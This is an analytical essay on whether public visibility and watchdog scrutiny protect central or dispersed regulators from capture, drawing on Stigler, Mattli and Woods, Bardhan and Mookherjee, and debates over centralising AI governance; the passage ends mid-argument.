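# Public visibility and watchdog scrutiny as a check on the capture of central and dispersed regulators

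## What is regulatory capture, and why might publicity prevent it?

Regulatory capture is a lasting shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated, caused by their influence. For example, a bank supervisor is captured if the banks' influence makes it lenient towards them. Scholars developed the idea while studying American agencies that regulated railways, airlines and broadcasting. They have since applied it to international rule-making. In *The Politics of Global Regulation*, Mattli and Woods look for the conditions under which international rules serve interests beyond those of a few powerful firms.

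Publicity is one proposed remedy for regulatory capture. If journalists, campaign groups and rival governments watch a regulator, its officials should find it harder to do favours quietly. This reasoning can easily lead to a preference for one prominent regulator over many little-known technical bodies. That preference has some practical importance because there are proposals for a single international agency for artificial intelligence.

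### Why a small group can beat a large one

The modern theory of capture starts with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Nearly everyone who writes about capture cites him, although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler treated regulation as a product that politicians supply to industries in exchange for votes and money. Industries seek subsidies, curbs on substitute products, fixed prices and, above all, protection from new competitors. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

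A majority of voters can put up with regulation that benefits an industry at their expense because each of them loses little. Stigler's main example was the quota on imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, or about $25 each for roughly 200 million people. That is too little to make a voter study petroleum policy, especially when one person's letter to a congressman will not change it. The quota was worth up to $2.5 billion in cash to refiners, so they had good reason to study the policy and lobby for it. Stigler thought that voters would have rejected the quota in a direct and informed vote. But voters choose representatives who decide hundreds of matters at once, and no representative can hold a seat on the combined support of people who mildly dislike oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy yards.

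The economist Mancur Olson described the underlying problem in 1965. Whoever campaigns for a public benefit spends the time and money, while everyone shares the gain, so each person waits for somebody else to start. Firms are also tempted to wait, but a handful of firms can share the expense. Stigler's data on occupational licensing offer a tentative example, though he called the results "not robust". Most licensed trades sell to the public at large, which does not organise against them. Veterinarians sell to livestock farmers, who can organise, and states with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later.

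Stigler's own account contains the case for publicity. He wrote that the distortion shrinks when citizens can learn about policy more easily, express their wishes more easily, or cast votes that are likelier to count. A newspaper investigation helps greatly with the first, since one reporter can spend a month on the oil quota and share the findings with half a million readers, but it helps much less with the other two.

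Later work has softened the theory. In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman used a formal version of it to show that a rational regulator balances the support of all interested groups, and so does not give the industry everything it wants. The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull goes further. His case studies, which Moss and Carpenter summarise in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, suggest that consumers and other diffuse groups organise far more often than Olson's logic implies, and that they have influence because people regard their claims as legitimate. If Trumbull is right, the public is less helpless than Stigler's theory implies, and there are organised groups that can act on what publicity reveals.

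### When is it fair to speak of capture?

Stigler inferred a regulation's purpose from its effects, assuming that whoever gained from a rule was the group it was meant to serve. For example, he noticed that in the early 1930s American states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed most with trains. This pattern could reflect railway influence, but Carrigan and Coglianese note that safety could also explain it, because states with long hauls may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger.

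Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move

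Showing that an industry wanted to control its regulator, or benefited from the regulator's decisions, is not enough to prove capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, since it could be made "of great use to the railroads". Generations of scholars have quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss argue that it is evidence only of what one interested observer expected. The evidence is weaker still in another textbook case, the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band. The commission supposedly meant to shield existing stations from competitors, but a re-examination of the record found that every major group, including listeners, had wanted the refusal.

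Carpenter and Moss accept that their strict test will miss some real cases of capture. This matters here because proof that an industry acted tends to consist of letters, minutes and testimony, which come to light where somebody has looked for them. An obscure regulator with no recorded capture may therefore be free of it, or may not have been investigated.

Capture also comes in degrees. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss from capture. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if B − K − C stays above the minimum that would justify having the regulation, and strong if C brings the total below it. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare, so a watchdog is worth having even if it only reduces C. They also think the typical form of capture has changed. The firms Stigler described wanted rules that kept rivals out, whereas firms today more often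 want rules loosened or left unenforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

Governments can also capture regulators. Carpenter and Moss allow "interest" to replace "industry" in their definition, with labour unions as their example, and the same substitution works for states. A state captures an international inspectorate when, as a government under inspection, it repeatedly steers the body away from its purpose. This is harder to establish than capture by a firm, because a member government often legitimately funds the body, votes on its decisions and nominates staff, so ordinary membership and capture can look similar from outside. The affected public also lives in many countries, which may disagree about what the public interest is.

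### Disclosure, attention, judgement and punishment

People who recommend "openness" as a cure for capture can mean several things. Suppose a national agency certifies child car seats by crash-testing them at 50 kilometres an hour. After meetings with manufacturers, it lowers the speed to 45 and calls the change a technical alignment.

The agency publishes the new test protocol on its website, with the speed in an annex on page 212. This is transparency, which is how much a body discloses, whether or not anyone looks. Visibility is how often the body and its decisions come to the public's notice. An agency can be more visible than its decisions, for example if its director appears on television every time a seat is recalled but no newspaper ever mentions the annex. Scrutiny begins when an engineer at a consumer association reads the annex, calculates that the lower speed removes almost a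 fifth of the impact energy, and asks which seats passed only because of the change. This doesn't prove capture, because 45 might be closer to the speed of real crashes. A sanction follows if a minister dismisses the director or a court strikes down the change. Without the prospect of a sanction, the agency can concede every point the engineer makes and leave the protocol as it is.

Lindstedt and Naurin (2005) make similar distinctions in *Transparency and Corruption*. For them, transparency means that people can get information, publicity means that a broad audience has taken it in, and accountability means that somebody faces consequences. They add that a leaked document may interest the press more than an official one because it was secret.

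### Fire alarms

Few legislators read an agency's work in detail, but in 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that they can control agencies anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still uses their distinction between two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, the US Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, as it does in annual budget hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine decisions, raise complaints and seek remedies, and it steps in when someone raises an alarm. The manual gives an example from 2014, when CNN and others reported long waits at veterans' hospitals and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists. Congress investigated and passed legislation. One of the alarms came from the Department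 of Veterans Affairs' own inspector general, so the case does not show that outside scrutiny would have been enough.

Fire alarms require little effort from the overseer because others watch the agency, but those others have their own interests. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, reason that a legislature can learn about an agency only by monitoring it directly, asking it, or listening to an informed third party. Direct monitoring takes time, the agency may withhold information, and the third party may mislead. If legislators still cannot tell good conduct from bad, their power to reward and punish is useless, and delegating authority amounts to giving it away.

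Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe several ways in which fire alarms go wrong, one of which bears directly on capture. Students complain when a teaching assistant marks them too low but never when the mark is too high. The economist Canice Prendergast found the same pattern in a model of public agencies, whose clients protest at a refusal but keep quiet about an undeserved favour. Similarly, a manufacturer will protest loudly if the car-seat agency unfairly fails its seat but say nothing if the agency unfairly passes it, and parents won't know about the error. Alarms raised only by the parties directly involved therefore push a regulator towards leniency, and only a watchdog with no stake in the certificate can push back.

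However, a watchdog with extreme views may raise so many alarms that the overseer stops listening. Alarms also persuade only if people can easily check them, because otherwise the accused can dismiss them as fake. And when the public can see what officials do but not the results until much later, officials may choose what is popular over what they know will work. Publicity may then reduce firms' influence over a regulator without clearly making its decisions better for the public.

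### The case for a prominent body

Regulation of an issue can range from central to dispersed. The International Atomic Energy Agency is near the central end. It inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world to check that no material goes into weapons. Networks of national regulators are closer to the dispersed end. For example, banking or securities supervisors agree common standards and then apply them at home under their own laws.

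The argument that publicity protects a central body better than a dispersed network needs all of the following to hold:

1. Outsiders notice the body.
2. They can see what it does.
3. They can judge what they see.
4. Someone can punish it.
5. It changes its conduct, either after punishment or to avoid it.

Prominence directly affects only whether outsiders notice an agency. A famous agency can still meet behind closed doors, issue decisions that only its own engineers understand, or answer to nobody with the power to dismiss its head. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the other four conditions holds half the time, given the ones before it. An agency that outsiders notice half the time would then correct its behaviour in about 3 per cent of cases. Constant notice would double that, but only to about 6 per cent. Prominence might also help indirectly, if public interest leads to demands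 for disclosure or draws experts to the subject, but those effects need evidence of their own.

Research on corruption suggests that the conditions depend on one another. In Lindstedt and Naurin's model, an official takes a bribe when its benefit exceeds the penalty for being held to account multiplied by the probability of that happening. A free press raises that probability only if people absorb what it prints and can act on it. Comparing 107 countries, they found that press freedom went with much less corruption where elections were relatively free and people relatively well educated, but made almost no difference where both were lacking. An earlier study had calculated that Norway's level of press freedom would bring Nigeria's corruption down to Belgium's level. After accounting for Nigeria's weaker elections, Lindstedt and Naurin estimated that corruption would fall only to Albania's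 level, and their estimate was so uncertain that it might not fall at all. Schnell (2023) is somewhat more hopeful in *To Know Is To Act*, a review of research from several disciplines, which finds that citizens react to news of corruption even where institutions are weak. Capture may be harder to prevent through publicity than bribery is. Bribery is a crime nearly everywhere, but much of what firms do to win over a regulator is legal, so exposing it does not by itself lead to prosecution.

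A rival claim is that a single regulator is easier to capture, because a firm or government that wants lenient rules has only one set of officials to win over, and those rules then apply everywhere. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, whom Moss and Carpenter quote, argued in 1999 that splitting authority among regulators makes collusion with industry costlier. Both claims could be true, since a central body may be better watched and also more worth capturing.

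## What did Mattli and Woods argue, and does it favour a central body?

The theory Mattli and Woods set out in "In Whose Benefit?", the opening chapter of *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009), is about how open a rule-making forum is and how many people press it for better rules. It does not address whether one body or twenty should make the rules. The book can seem at first to support a prominent central body, because its publisher calls it a "wake-up call to proponents of network governance" and Mattli and Woods think that powerful firms hijack rules more easily at the global level than at home.

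### Supply and demand

Mattli and Woods treat good regulation as needing both supply and demand. Institutional supply is how open, fair, accessible and transparent the forum is. It is "limited" when a small club meets in secret, and "extensive" when outsiders can attend or comment and can object at several points, and when officials follow set procedures and somebody oversees them.

Some legal scholars hope that better procedures will be enough to prevent capture. Mattli and Woods disagree, as Lall explains in *From failure to failure* (2012). An open consultation helps only those who turn up, and the firms with the most at stake are the likeliest to do so. Mattli and Woods therefore add three demand conditions:

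- **Information:** the people whom the existing rules harm know what capture costs them.
- **Interests:** those people have allies, whom Mattli and Woods call entrepreneurs, with technical expertise, money and an organisation.
- **Ideas:** the allies share a view of how to regulate, so that they can all ask for the same thing.

Stigler's voters lacked information about the oil quota. Entrepreneurs help with Olson's problem because they put in the time and money that organising takes. An entrepreneur can be a public official, a campaign group or a company, since a firm that already meets a strict standard gains when its rivals have to meet it too. Shared ideas matter because people may agree after a scandal that a regulator failed and still want different things, such as a ban, compulsory insurance or more inspectors. An industry that wants no change can then wait for their coalition to break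 up.

News coverage mostly supplies information. It may also help a campaign group raise money, but newspapers usually move on to other stories long before a committee finishes drafting.

### Four outcomes

Putting supply and demand together gives four possible outcomes:

| | Weak demand | Broad demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed forum** | Sustained capture | Naming and shaming, with partial concessions |
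| **Open forum** | De facto capture | Common interest regulation |

Suppose the car-seat agency and its foreign counterparts form an international committee to agree on a single crash test. Suppose also that manufacturers want to run it at 45 kilometres an hour, though 50 would protect children better. If the committee meets in private and nobody outside the industry follows its work, the manufacturers' engineers write the test and the committee adopts 45. The capture lasts because nobody has both the knowledge and the means to challenge the decision.

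Now suppose a consumer association crash-tests a dozen seats at 50 and publishes film of the ones that break. Parents are furious, but the committee is still closed, so they have no draft to comment on and nowhere to appeal. They can still embarrass the manufacturers and the committee. Manufacturers may then strengthen their worst seats, and the committee may restore the higher test speed for infant carriers while keeping 45 for everything else. Mattli and Woods expect partial concessions like these when demand is broad but the forum is closed.

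An open committee can still reach the same result as the secret one. It posts its draft online, invites comments for ninety days and answers every one, but all the comments come from manufacturers because nobody else has read the draft. The committee adopts 45, which is de facto capture. A book review in *Journal of Global Analysis Vol. 3 No. 2* makes the point that without broad demand, a formally open forum is inaccessible in practice. Such capture is hard to expose because the committee followed every procedure and has the records to prove it.

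Mattli and Woods expect regulation to serve the common interest only when the forum is open and demand for such regulation is broad. In the example, the consumer association submits its crash data, a manufacturer whose seats already pass at 50 supports it, and both can challenge a committee that ignores the evidence.

Porter (2011), in *Third time lucky or out after three strikes?*, calls this a process approach. Mattli and Woods specify the conditions that tend to produce rules in the public interest, so they don't have to decide which rules those are. But the conditions can't prove capture in a particular case. The definition that Lall quotes from their chapter requires "de facto control" by the regulated interests, which lets them enrich themselves at society's expense. A secretive committee that nobody watches might still choose 50, and showing that it had been captured would require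 the kind of evidence that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

Scholars who start from the framework can also reach opposite verdicts. Lall thinks large banks captured the most recent capital rules of the Basel Committee, a network of bank supervisors, while Porter thinks those rules serve the public on balance. Porter looks at results as well as process, asking whether the standards are hard on the industry and, if so, whether the industry gets them reversed.

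### How tanker disasters created demand

Shipping shows how demand can arise where there was little before. In the same volume, *Racing to the Top . . . at Last* (Barrows, 2009) examines how ship safety rules eventually became stricter, and tanker disasters are central to its account. Shipowners can register a vessel in almost any country, and that country, called the flag state, has the main duty to enforce the rules on board. Registries that compete for owners' fees have a reason to be lenient. If a lightly regulated tanker breaks up, much of the damage falls on people living along another country's coast.

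On 18 March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker almost 300 metres long, ran aground between Land's End and the Isles of Scilly, and its oil fouled beaches in England and France. A Bermudian company owned the ship, which flew the Liberian flag. Rares (2017), in *Ships that Changed the Law*, calls it the world's first major oil tanker disaster and traces the first international regime on liability and compensation for oil pollution to it. In 1969 governments agreed a convention that made tanker owners liable for pollution without proof of fault, with some exceptions, and required larger tankers to carry insurance.

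All three demand conditions are easy to find here. The wreck gave people information about a risk that few had thought about. Coastal governments were well-placed entrepreneurs because they had lawyers, money and seats at the negotiations. "The owner pays" was an idea simple enough for them to unite behind.

Better rules alone did not solve the problem of lenient flag states. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, also registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, under which each inspects foreign ships in its own ports and can detain unsafe ones whatever flag they fly.

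Two features of this history matter for the argument about central bodies. First, the public noticed the oil, and hardly anyone needed to have heard of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, as the International Maritime Organization was then called. A weak crash test, by contrast, might cause a slight rise in injuries scattered across thirty countries, which would be much harder to notice. Second, both kinds of institution contributed to the improvement. The central body was the forum for the liability convention, while the Paris Memorandum is a dispersed network of national regulators.

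Shipping is only one industry, and its disasters produced unusually striking images. Shipping is also a poor model to copy, because the public learned about the weak rules only after the damage was done.

### Capture after the negotiation, and before it

Mattli and Woods follow regulation through stages, from setting the agenda and negotiating the rules to implementing, monitoring and enforcing them. Supply and demand can change between stages. Mattli and Woods warn in particular that governments may negotiate in the open and then leave implementation to a closed group.

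In the car-seat example, campaigners might win a well-publicised vote for a higher test speed of 50 kilometres an hour. A working party must then decide which dummy to use, how far its head may move, and how many seats in a batch can fail before the manufacturer must withdraw the model. A lenient decision on any of these could cancel the effect of the higher speed. Reporters who covered the vote are unlikely to attend the working party, even if a world-famous body set it up. A regulator's overall prominence is therefore a poor guide to how well outsiders watch its work at a given stage.

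Lall thinks that attention can also come too late to influence the early stages of rule-making. He accepts that Mattli and Woods's conditions are important but criticises their framework as static, because it leaves out the order in which groups get involved. In his account, rule-making is a long bargain in which early choices become more expensive to reverse each month, as regulators spend years developing an approach and firms buy systems to comply with it. The groups that get involved first therefore have disproportionate influence.

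Lall expects those groups to be the ones with the best information about regulators' plans, not necessarily the richest. They typically get this information through personal contacts, whereas journalists often start from a published draft. By then, regulators running an open forum may be willing to hear objections but find most of them too difficult to act on.

Lall limits his claim to negotiators who have little effective accountability at home. If well-informed legislators have to ratify an agreement, latecomers can get it rejected, so arriving first brings little advantage. This could favour a central body, since governments usually create one by treaty and treaties often need ratification. But it would help mainly when the body is founded. Many treaty bodies later issue technical rules that no parliament votes on, and Lall warns that even a formal vote means little when legislators don't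 understand the subject.

### Openness is different from centralisation

A central forum can still be closed. The United Nations Security Council is among the most famous bodies in the world, but its members settle much of their business in private consultations. The Paris Memorandum, by contrast, is a network and is fairly open. Its authorities publish the names of ships they detain and rank flag states by their safety record, so a journalist can look up how Liberian or Panamanian ships performed last year.

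Mattli and Woods compare global institutions with domestic ones. They argue in their book that many global institutions are less transparent, and that the media and public officials hold them to account much less. Taken on its own, this counts against moving authority upwards, because a government that transfers a decision from its national regulator to an international agency may be removing it from the scrutiny of parliament, courts and newspapers.

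Similarly, Stewart (2014), in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, describes how moving regulation to the global level has strengthened governments' executives relative to legislatures and courts. Within a country, legislatures and courts can often protect people who are too weakly organised to protect themselves.

Networks might keep more of that domestic scrutiny. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter points out that they consist largely of national officials, who remain responsible to their national constituencies for what they do with colleagues abroad. A network of thirty car-seat agencies therefore has thirty parliaments and thirty sets of newspapers that could raise questions about it. But Slaughter (2004) also notes in *Accountability in Global Governance Through Transnational Networks* that the networks together form a system of global governance,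 which ought to answer to the whole world. Each national audience can question only its own officials, who can always reply that they were outvoted or had to compromise. Lall doubts even this national accountability, because the Basel Committee's members came from independent agencies over which legislators had little control, so their accountability at home existed mainly on paper.

Stewart finds that treaty-based organisations such as the World Trade Organization and networks such as the Basel Committee both tend overall to favour powerful states and well-organised economic interests. Like Lindstedt and Naurin, he reserves "accountability" for cases where somebody can impose consequences. In most international bodies, member governments and funders hold that power. A newspaper can damage a body's reputation, which Stewart counts as a separate and looser form of influence. He still sees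 some promise in networks that decide by consensus among many stakeholders, because they may give weaker groups a part in the decision.

Stewart considers centralisation as a remedy, since overarching global institutions could supervise the specialised bodies, fill gaps in protection and correct their bias. But he judges the obstacles overwhelming for the foreseeable future and prefers to reform existing bodies one at a time. These institutions would oversee many fields, so his pessimism applies less directly to a single agency for a single issue.

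### Why captured interests may prefer networks

The closest thing to an argument for central bodies in Mattli and Woods's book is its last chapter, *Economic Integration and Global Governance*. In it, Kahler and Lake (2009) ask why economic integration has produced so little supranationalism, the transfer of authority from states to a body above them. Part of their answer, as quoted in a review of the book, is that "national governance within the boundaries of the territorial sovereign state remains dominant". National regulators mostly keep their powers and coordinate through informal networks.

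Kahler and Lake argue that some interests prefer informal networks of national regulators to a supranational body. If an industry has already captured its regulator at home, a supranational body is a threat because it could overrule that regulator. An informal network is safer for the industry because national officials can exchange information and agree on broad principles while leaving the favourable rules at home more or less unchanged.

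Kahler and Lake do not think that supranational bodies are inherently more or less prone to capture, so the argument does not necessarily favour one. The risk depends on who shapes the body and who influences it afterwards. A group that keeps losing to its national regulator, for example, might welcome a supranational body that could overrule that regulator. The public may gain if the group is a consumer movement, but it may lose in every member country at once if the group is an industry that wants weaker rules.

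Their argument also affects how to interpret evidence about networks. If a researcher found more capture in networks than in central bodies, the networks' obscurity might be the cause. But the same pattern would appear if industries that had already captured their national regulators pushed for networks and blocked anything stronger. Capture would then have come before the network, so replacing the network with a central body would achieve less than the comparison suggests, particularly as the same industries would lobby the governments writing the new body's charter.

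### The missing premise

Mattli and Woods give good reasons to want an open forum and broad demand. These reasons favour a central body only if central bodies are more open than dispersed networks, or if more people watch them. Neither follows from the framework, and Mattli and Woods's low opinion of global institutions in general makes it risky to assume either.

The two versions of the premise would also justify different conclusions. If central bodies are more open, they have better institutional supply, but without broad demand the likely result is still de facto capture. If they are more closely watched, the public probably has better information, but that is only one of the three demand conditions. Somebody still has to organise the campaign and find a proposal its supporters can agree on. Even then, a central body that stays closed would probably make little more than partial concessions.

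A defender of central bodies could reply that attention itself brings about the other conditions. A well-known agency gives campaigners an obvious target, so they may find it easier to recruit members and agree on demands than if they had to follow twenty committees. Public pressure might then force the agency to open its meetings. Mattli and Woods's framework is consistent with this, but it gives no reason to expect it more often from a central body than from a network. To test that, someone would have to compare the two on similar issues and check that the attention reached the stages where the important decisions were made.

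## In theory, is one regulator harder to capture than many?

### Madison's larger republic

The classic argument that size protects a government from special interests is older than regulatory agencies. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), James Madison urged New Yorkers to support the proposed American constitution partly because a large republic would control factions better than a small one. He defined a faction as any group of citizens, large or small, who share a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or with the community's lasting interests.

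Madison's remedy was to "extend the sphere". A larger republic contains more kinds of people, so a single interest is less likely to form a majority. If a majority does want to oppress the rest, its members are more scattered, so they find it harder to discover how strong they are and to act together. He added that people who know their purposes are dishonourable distrust one another, and more so when more of them have to agree.

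Madison was thinking mainly of majorities, and he expected voters to defeat a selfish minority by outvoting it. Stigler's oil refiners were a tiny minority, but they kept their quota because voters never had a separate vote on it. Madison's point about organisation still applies to capture, though how well depends on the industry. Landlords spread across a continent are harder to organise than those in one town, who can meet in a hall. But if the same four manufacturers sell car seats in every country, then after regulation moves from thirty capitals to one, the same four companies have to coordinate, and they have only one set of rules to agree on.

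The point about distrust can also be an argument for having many regulators. A firm that wants to capture ten agencies needs ten sets of officials to keep quiet, and any of them might talk. Madison also warned that representatives with too many constituents would know too little about local circumstances, and he praised the constitution for leaving local matters to the states.

### Votes, money and attention

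By the end of the twentieth century, economists had written a great deal about capture but had rarely compared local with national government. Bardhan and Mookherjee (2000), in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, modeled this comparison. Two parties compete for office by promising policies to poor, middle-income and rich voters. Informed voters consider how each policy would affect them, while uninformed voters respond to campaign spending. Party loyalty also influences both groups. Only the rich have a lobby, which offers the parties money in return for policies it likes. Some of the rich fund the lobby and the rest free-ride.

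A party that wants to win does not weigh everyone's welfare equally. For each class, the weight of one voter in its calculations is:

- **poor or middle-income voter:** the informed share of that class
- **rich voter:** the informed share of the rich + L × h × u × G

Here L is the share of the rich who contribute, h is how effectively campaign money wins votes, u is the uninformed share of voters, and G is the party's chance of winning. The extra term for the rich grows with u because money sways only the uninformed, and with G because the lobby gets its policy only if the party it paid takes office. If everyone were informed, u would be zero, every voter would have a weight of 1, and the parties would maximise average welfare.

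In this made-up example, 40 per cent of voters are poor, 40 per cent are middle-income and 20 per cent are rich. Half the rich contribute, G is 0.5 and h is 1. The two columns differ only in how many people follow what the government does.

| | Little media attention | More media attention |
|---|---|---|
| Informed share: poor, middle-income, rich | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 |
| Uninformed share of all voters | 0.64 | 0.42 |
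| Extra weight of a rich voter from money | 0.16 | 0.105 |
| Total weight of a rich voter | 0.76 | 0.805 |
| Weight of a poor voter | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rich voter's weight relative to a poor voter's | 3.8 | 1.6 |

If the left-hand column describes local government and the right-hand column national government, then national government is much less biased towards the rich. This is close to the argument for a prominent regulator. But most of the improvement comes from poor voters paying more attention, which gives parties a reason to please them, rather than from any change in the influence of campaign contributions. Even without contributions, a rich voter would still count three times as much as a poor one in the left-hand column, because a party gains nothing by pleasing people who won't notice.

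Madison's point about organisation enters through L. Suppose the rich are harder to organise nationally, so that only a quarter of them contribute. With little media attention, the ratio falls from 3.8 to 3.4, a much smaller change than the one attention produces. Organisation would matter more if campaign money won more votes.

Capture also depends on who is paying attention. If a central body is known mainly to readers of the financial press, the informed shares might become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. More voters would be informed than in the left-hand column, but a rich voter would count 5.2 times as much as a poor one. Bardhan and Mookherjee list this gap in awareness between classes as a separate cause of capture. More news coverage could therefore increase capture if the additional readers were mostly people with a stake in lenient rules.

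### What pulls the other way

The model predicts the same amount of capture in local and national government when four conditions hold: the districts are identical and swing together, the national election is won by majority, voters are equally well informed at both levels, and the rich are equally well organised at both. When Bardhan and Mookherjee make voters better informed or the lobby less cohesive at the national level, local government becomes the more captured of the two, as Madison's followers would expect. Changing the other conditions has less consistent effects.

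One such change concerns how predictable elections are. Local contests can depend on local events, such as a quarrel over a mayor, which tend to cancel out across a country. So if one party is ahead everywhere, its national victory is more certain than its victory in any particular town. A lobby gets more for its money from a likely winner, so it has more reason to pay the dominant party nationally. In the left-hand column of the table, raising that party's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the ratio from 3.8 to 4.3. The effect reverses if each party dominates half the districts. Local elections are then predictable and the national one is close, so the national government is captured less than local governments are.

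Campaign money is also more useful in a national election because a party can spend it where voters are least informed and each dollar wins the most votes, so the lobby can demand more in return. In the simplest version of the model, the national government ends up as captured as the most captured local one. If extra spending gradually becomes less effective, the national government falls somewhere between the most and least captured local governments. Centralisation then helps people in the districts with the most inequality and harms people in those with the least. Similarly, in an international agency where each government has one vote, an industry could concentrate on the governments whose publics pay least attention.

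Coalitions strengthen the case for national government. In *Relative Capture of Local and Central Governments*, a longer version of the analysis, Bardhan and Mookherjee (2002) find that power-sharing between parties limits national capture, because whoever captures one party still has to compromise with the other.

Bardhan and Mookherjee conclude that theory alone cannot settle which level of government is more prone to capture, and that the answer probably varies from place to place. Some of the evidence they and others cite conflicts. A study of a schooling programme in Bangladesh found that aid reached its intended recipients more often at the local level. In Russia, by contrast, Olivier Blanchard and Andrei Shleifer argued that old industrial firms had captured provincial governors, who gave the firms money and protected them from new competitors. According to Mookherjee's *Political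 Decentralization* (2014), they reasoned that the central government was less susceptible because it was larger and any one factory's closure affected it less.

The model fits regulators only loosely. In it, each local government makes all the decisions for its own district, much as a national car-seat agency does for its country. Many dispersed networks instead divide an issue by subject, so one body sets the crash test and another sets the labelling rules. Bardhan and Mookherjee also assume that national government attracts more media attention than local government. Testing whether international bodies also attract more would require measuring news coverage.

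### Regulators whom nobody elects

Voters in Bardhan and Mookherjee's model can remove the government, but voters usually can't remove a regulator. *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley 2002) explains why this difference can matter a good deal, even though elected politicians appoint the regulator and want to please the same voters.

As with the oil quota, voters judge a government on many issues at once. A party can therefore let its appointees favour the electricity company without losing voters who like its health policy. If voters elect the regulator separately, electricity prices are the main issue in that election, and a candidate who favours the company is likely to lose. *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) makes this argument and tests it on American states, some of which elect their utility regulators.

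In a comparison of 40 states that each chose their regulators the same way throughout 1960–1997, households in states that elected them paid about $60 a year less for electricity at 1992 prices, after allowing for differences in costs and other characteristics. Elected regulators also passed less of any change in costs on to customers. But their states had more power cuts, perhaps because low prices discouraged companies from investing. This evidence is only suggestive, since states that elect regulators may differ in other ways. An earlier review had found that the method of choosing regulators made little difference to the average customer.

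Appointment therefore weakens the link between attention and good conduct. In the table above, informed voters matter because they will vote on what the government does for them. When regulation is one issue among hundreds, a voter may know exactly what the regulator did and still vote on something else. An international agency is a further step removed from voters, because they choose governments, which then jointly choose its head. Prominence would help most if it made the issue important enough to change votes, which takes more than making the agency well known.

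Voters may find other ways to apply pressure. Besley mentions a 1981 study by the political scientist William Gormley, who found that consumer movements were much more likely to be active in states with appointed regulators. One explanation is that campaigners organise where they cannot vote for regulators. That would support the idea that watchdogs can partly replace elections, although the finding does not measure how much they achieve.

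An unelected regulator may also respond badly to attention. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models officials who are otherwise public-spirited but dislike criticism, so they make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and their mistakes out of public view. Since a manufacturer protests only when a decision goes against it, an official at the car-seat agency may pass a doubtful seat to avoid the complaint, even if she has received no favour. More publicity makes this more likely if it mostly amplifies the manufacturer's complaints, and less likely if it leads her to expect criticism from consumer groups for passing a bad seat.

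### One target or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) warn that a central institution may reduce the cost of lobbying by offering "a single locus of influence". They give the example of the World Health Organization, which they say came under undue corporate influence during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. The WHO was well known at the time, so if they are right, its prominence was not enough to protect it.

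The stakes are also higher with a single regulator, because its failure affects every issue it handles. Cihon and colleagues point out that a decentralised arrangement fails to the same extent only if all its parts break down at once. They also worry that the public failure of a flagship AI institution could discredit later, better proposals.

However, Cihon and colleagues recognise that a network might be easier for powerful actors to capture because those actors can best afford to send someone to every forum. Suppose that following one technical committee properly takes one full-time expert, and that a large company can employ twenty while a campaign group can employ two. If a single committee makes the rules, both can take part, though the company still has more people to prepare its case. If the work is split among ten committees, the company can attend them all but the group has to choose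 two, so the company may face no informed opponent in the other eight. They note elsewhere that AI governance meetings, held simultaneously in different parts of the world, already place a heavy burden on civil society.

Dividing authority among several regulators makes lobbying more expensive for everyone. This protects the public if the added expense deters firms, but harms it if the expense mainly deters watchdogs. Harm seems more likely when firms are wealthy and have a great deal at stake, though small firms might give up before a well-funded campaign group does.

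One advantage of having several regulators is that watchdogs can compare them. Economists call this yardstick competition, and Mookherjee includes it among the arguments for decentralisation. If twenty-nine national agencies fail a car seat and the thirtieth passes it, a reporter can ask why without knowing much engineering. The reporter would have no such clue if there were only one agency and it passed the seat. The comparison is less useful if the regulators coordinate their decisions, or if conditions differ so much that disagreement is normal.

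### Dividing regulators so that they can't collude

A more subtle argument for several regulators does not depend on the cost of lobbying. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that splitting supervision among self-interested regulators can make it cheaper for a government to prevent capture. A simpler version by Laffont and Mathieu Meleu appears in an appendix to Laffont (2000), *Multiregulation and Development*.

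Suppose a government pays a company to provide a public service, and only the company knows whether its costs are low or high. A low-cost company can make extra money by pretending its costs are high. The government employs a regulator, who sometimes finds proof of the true costs, but the company can offer the regulator a share of the extra money to hide it. To keep the regulator honest, the government has to pay a reward for revealing the proof, and the reward has to be at least as attractive as the bribe.

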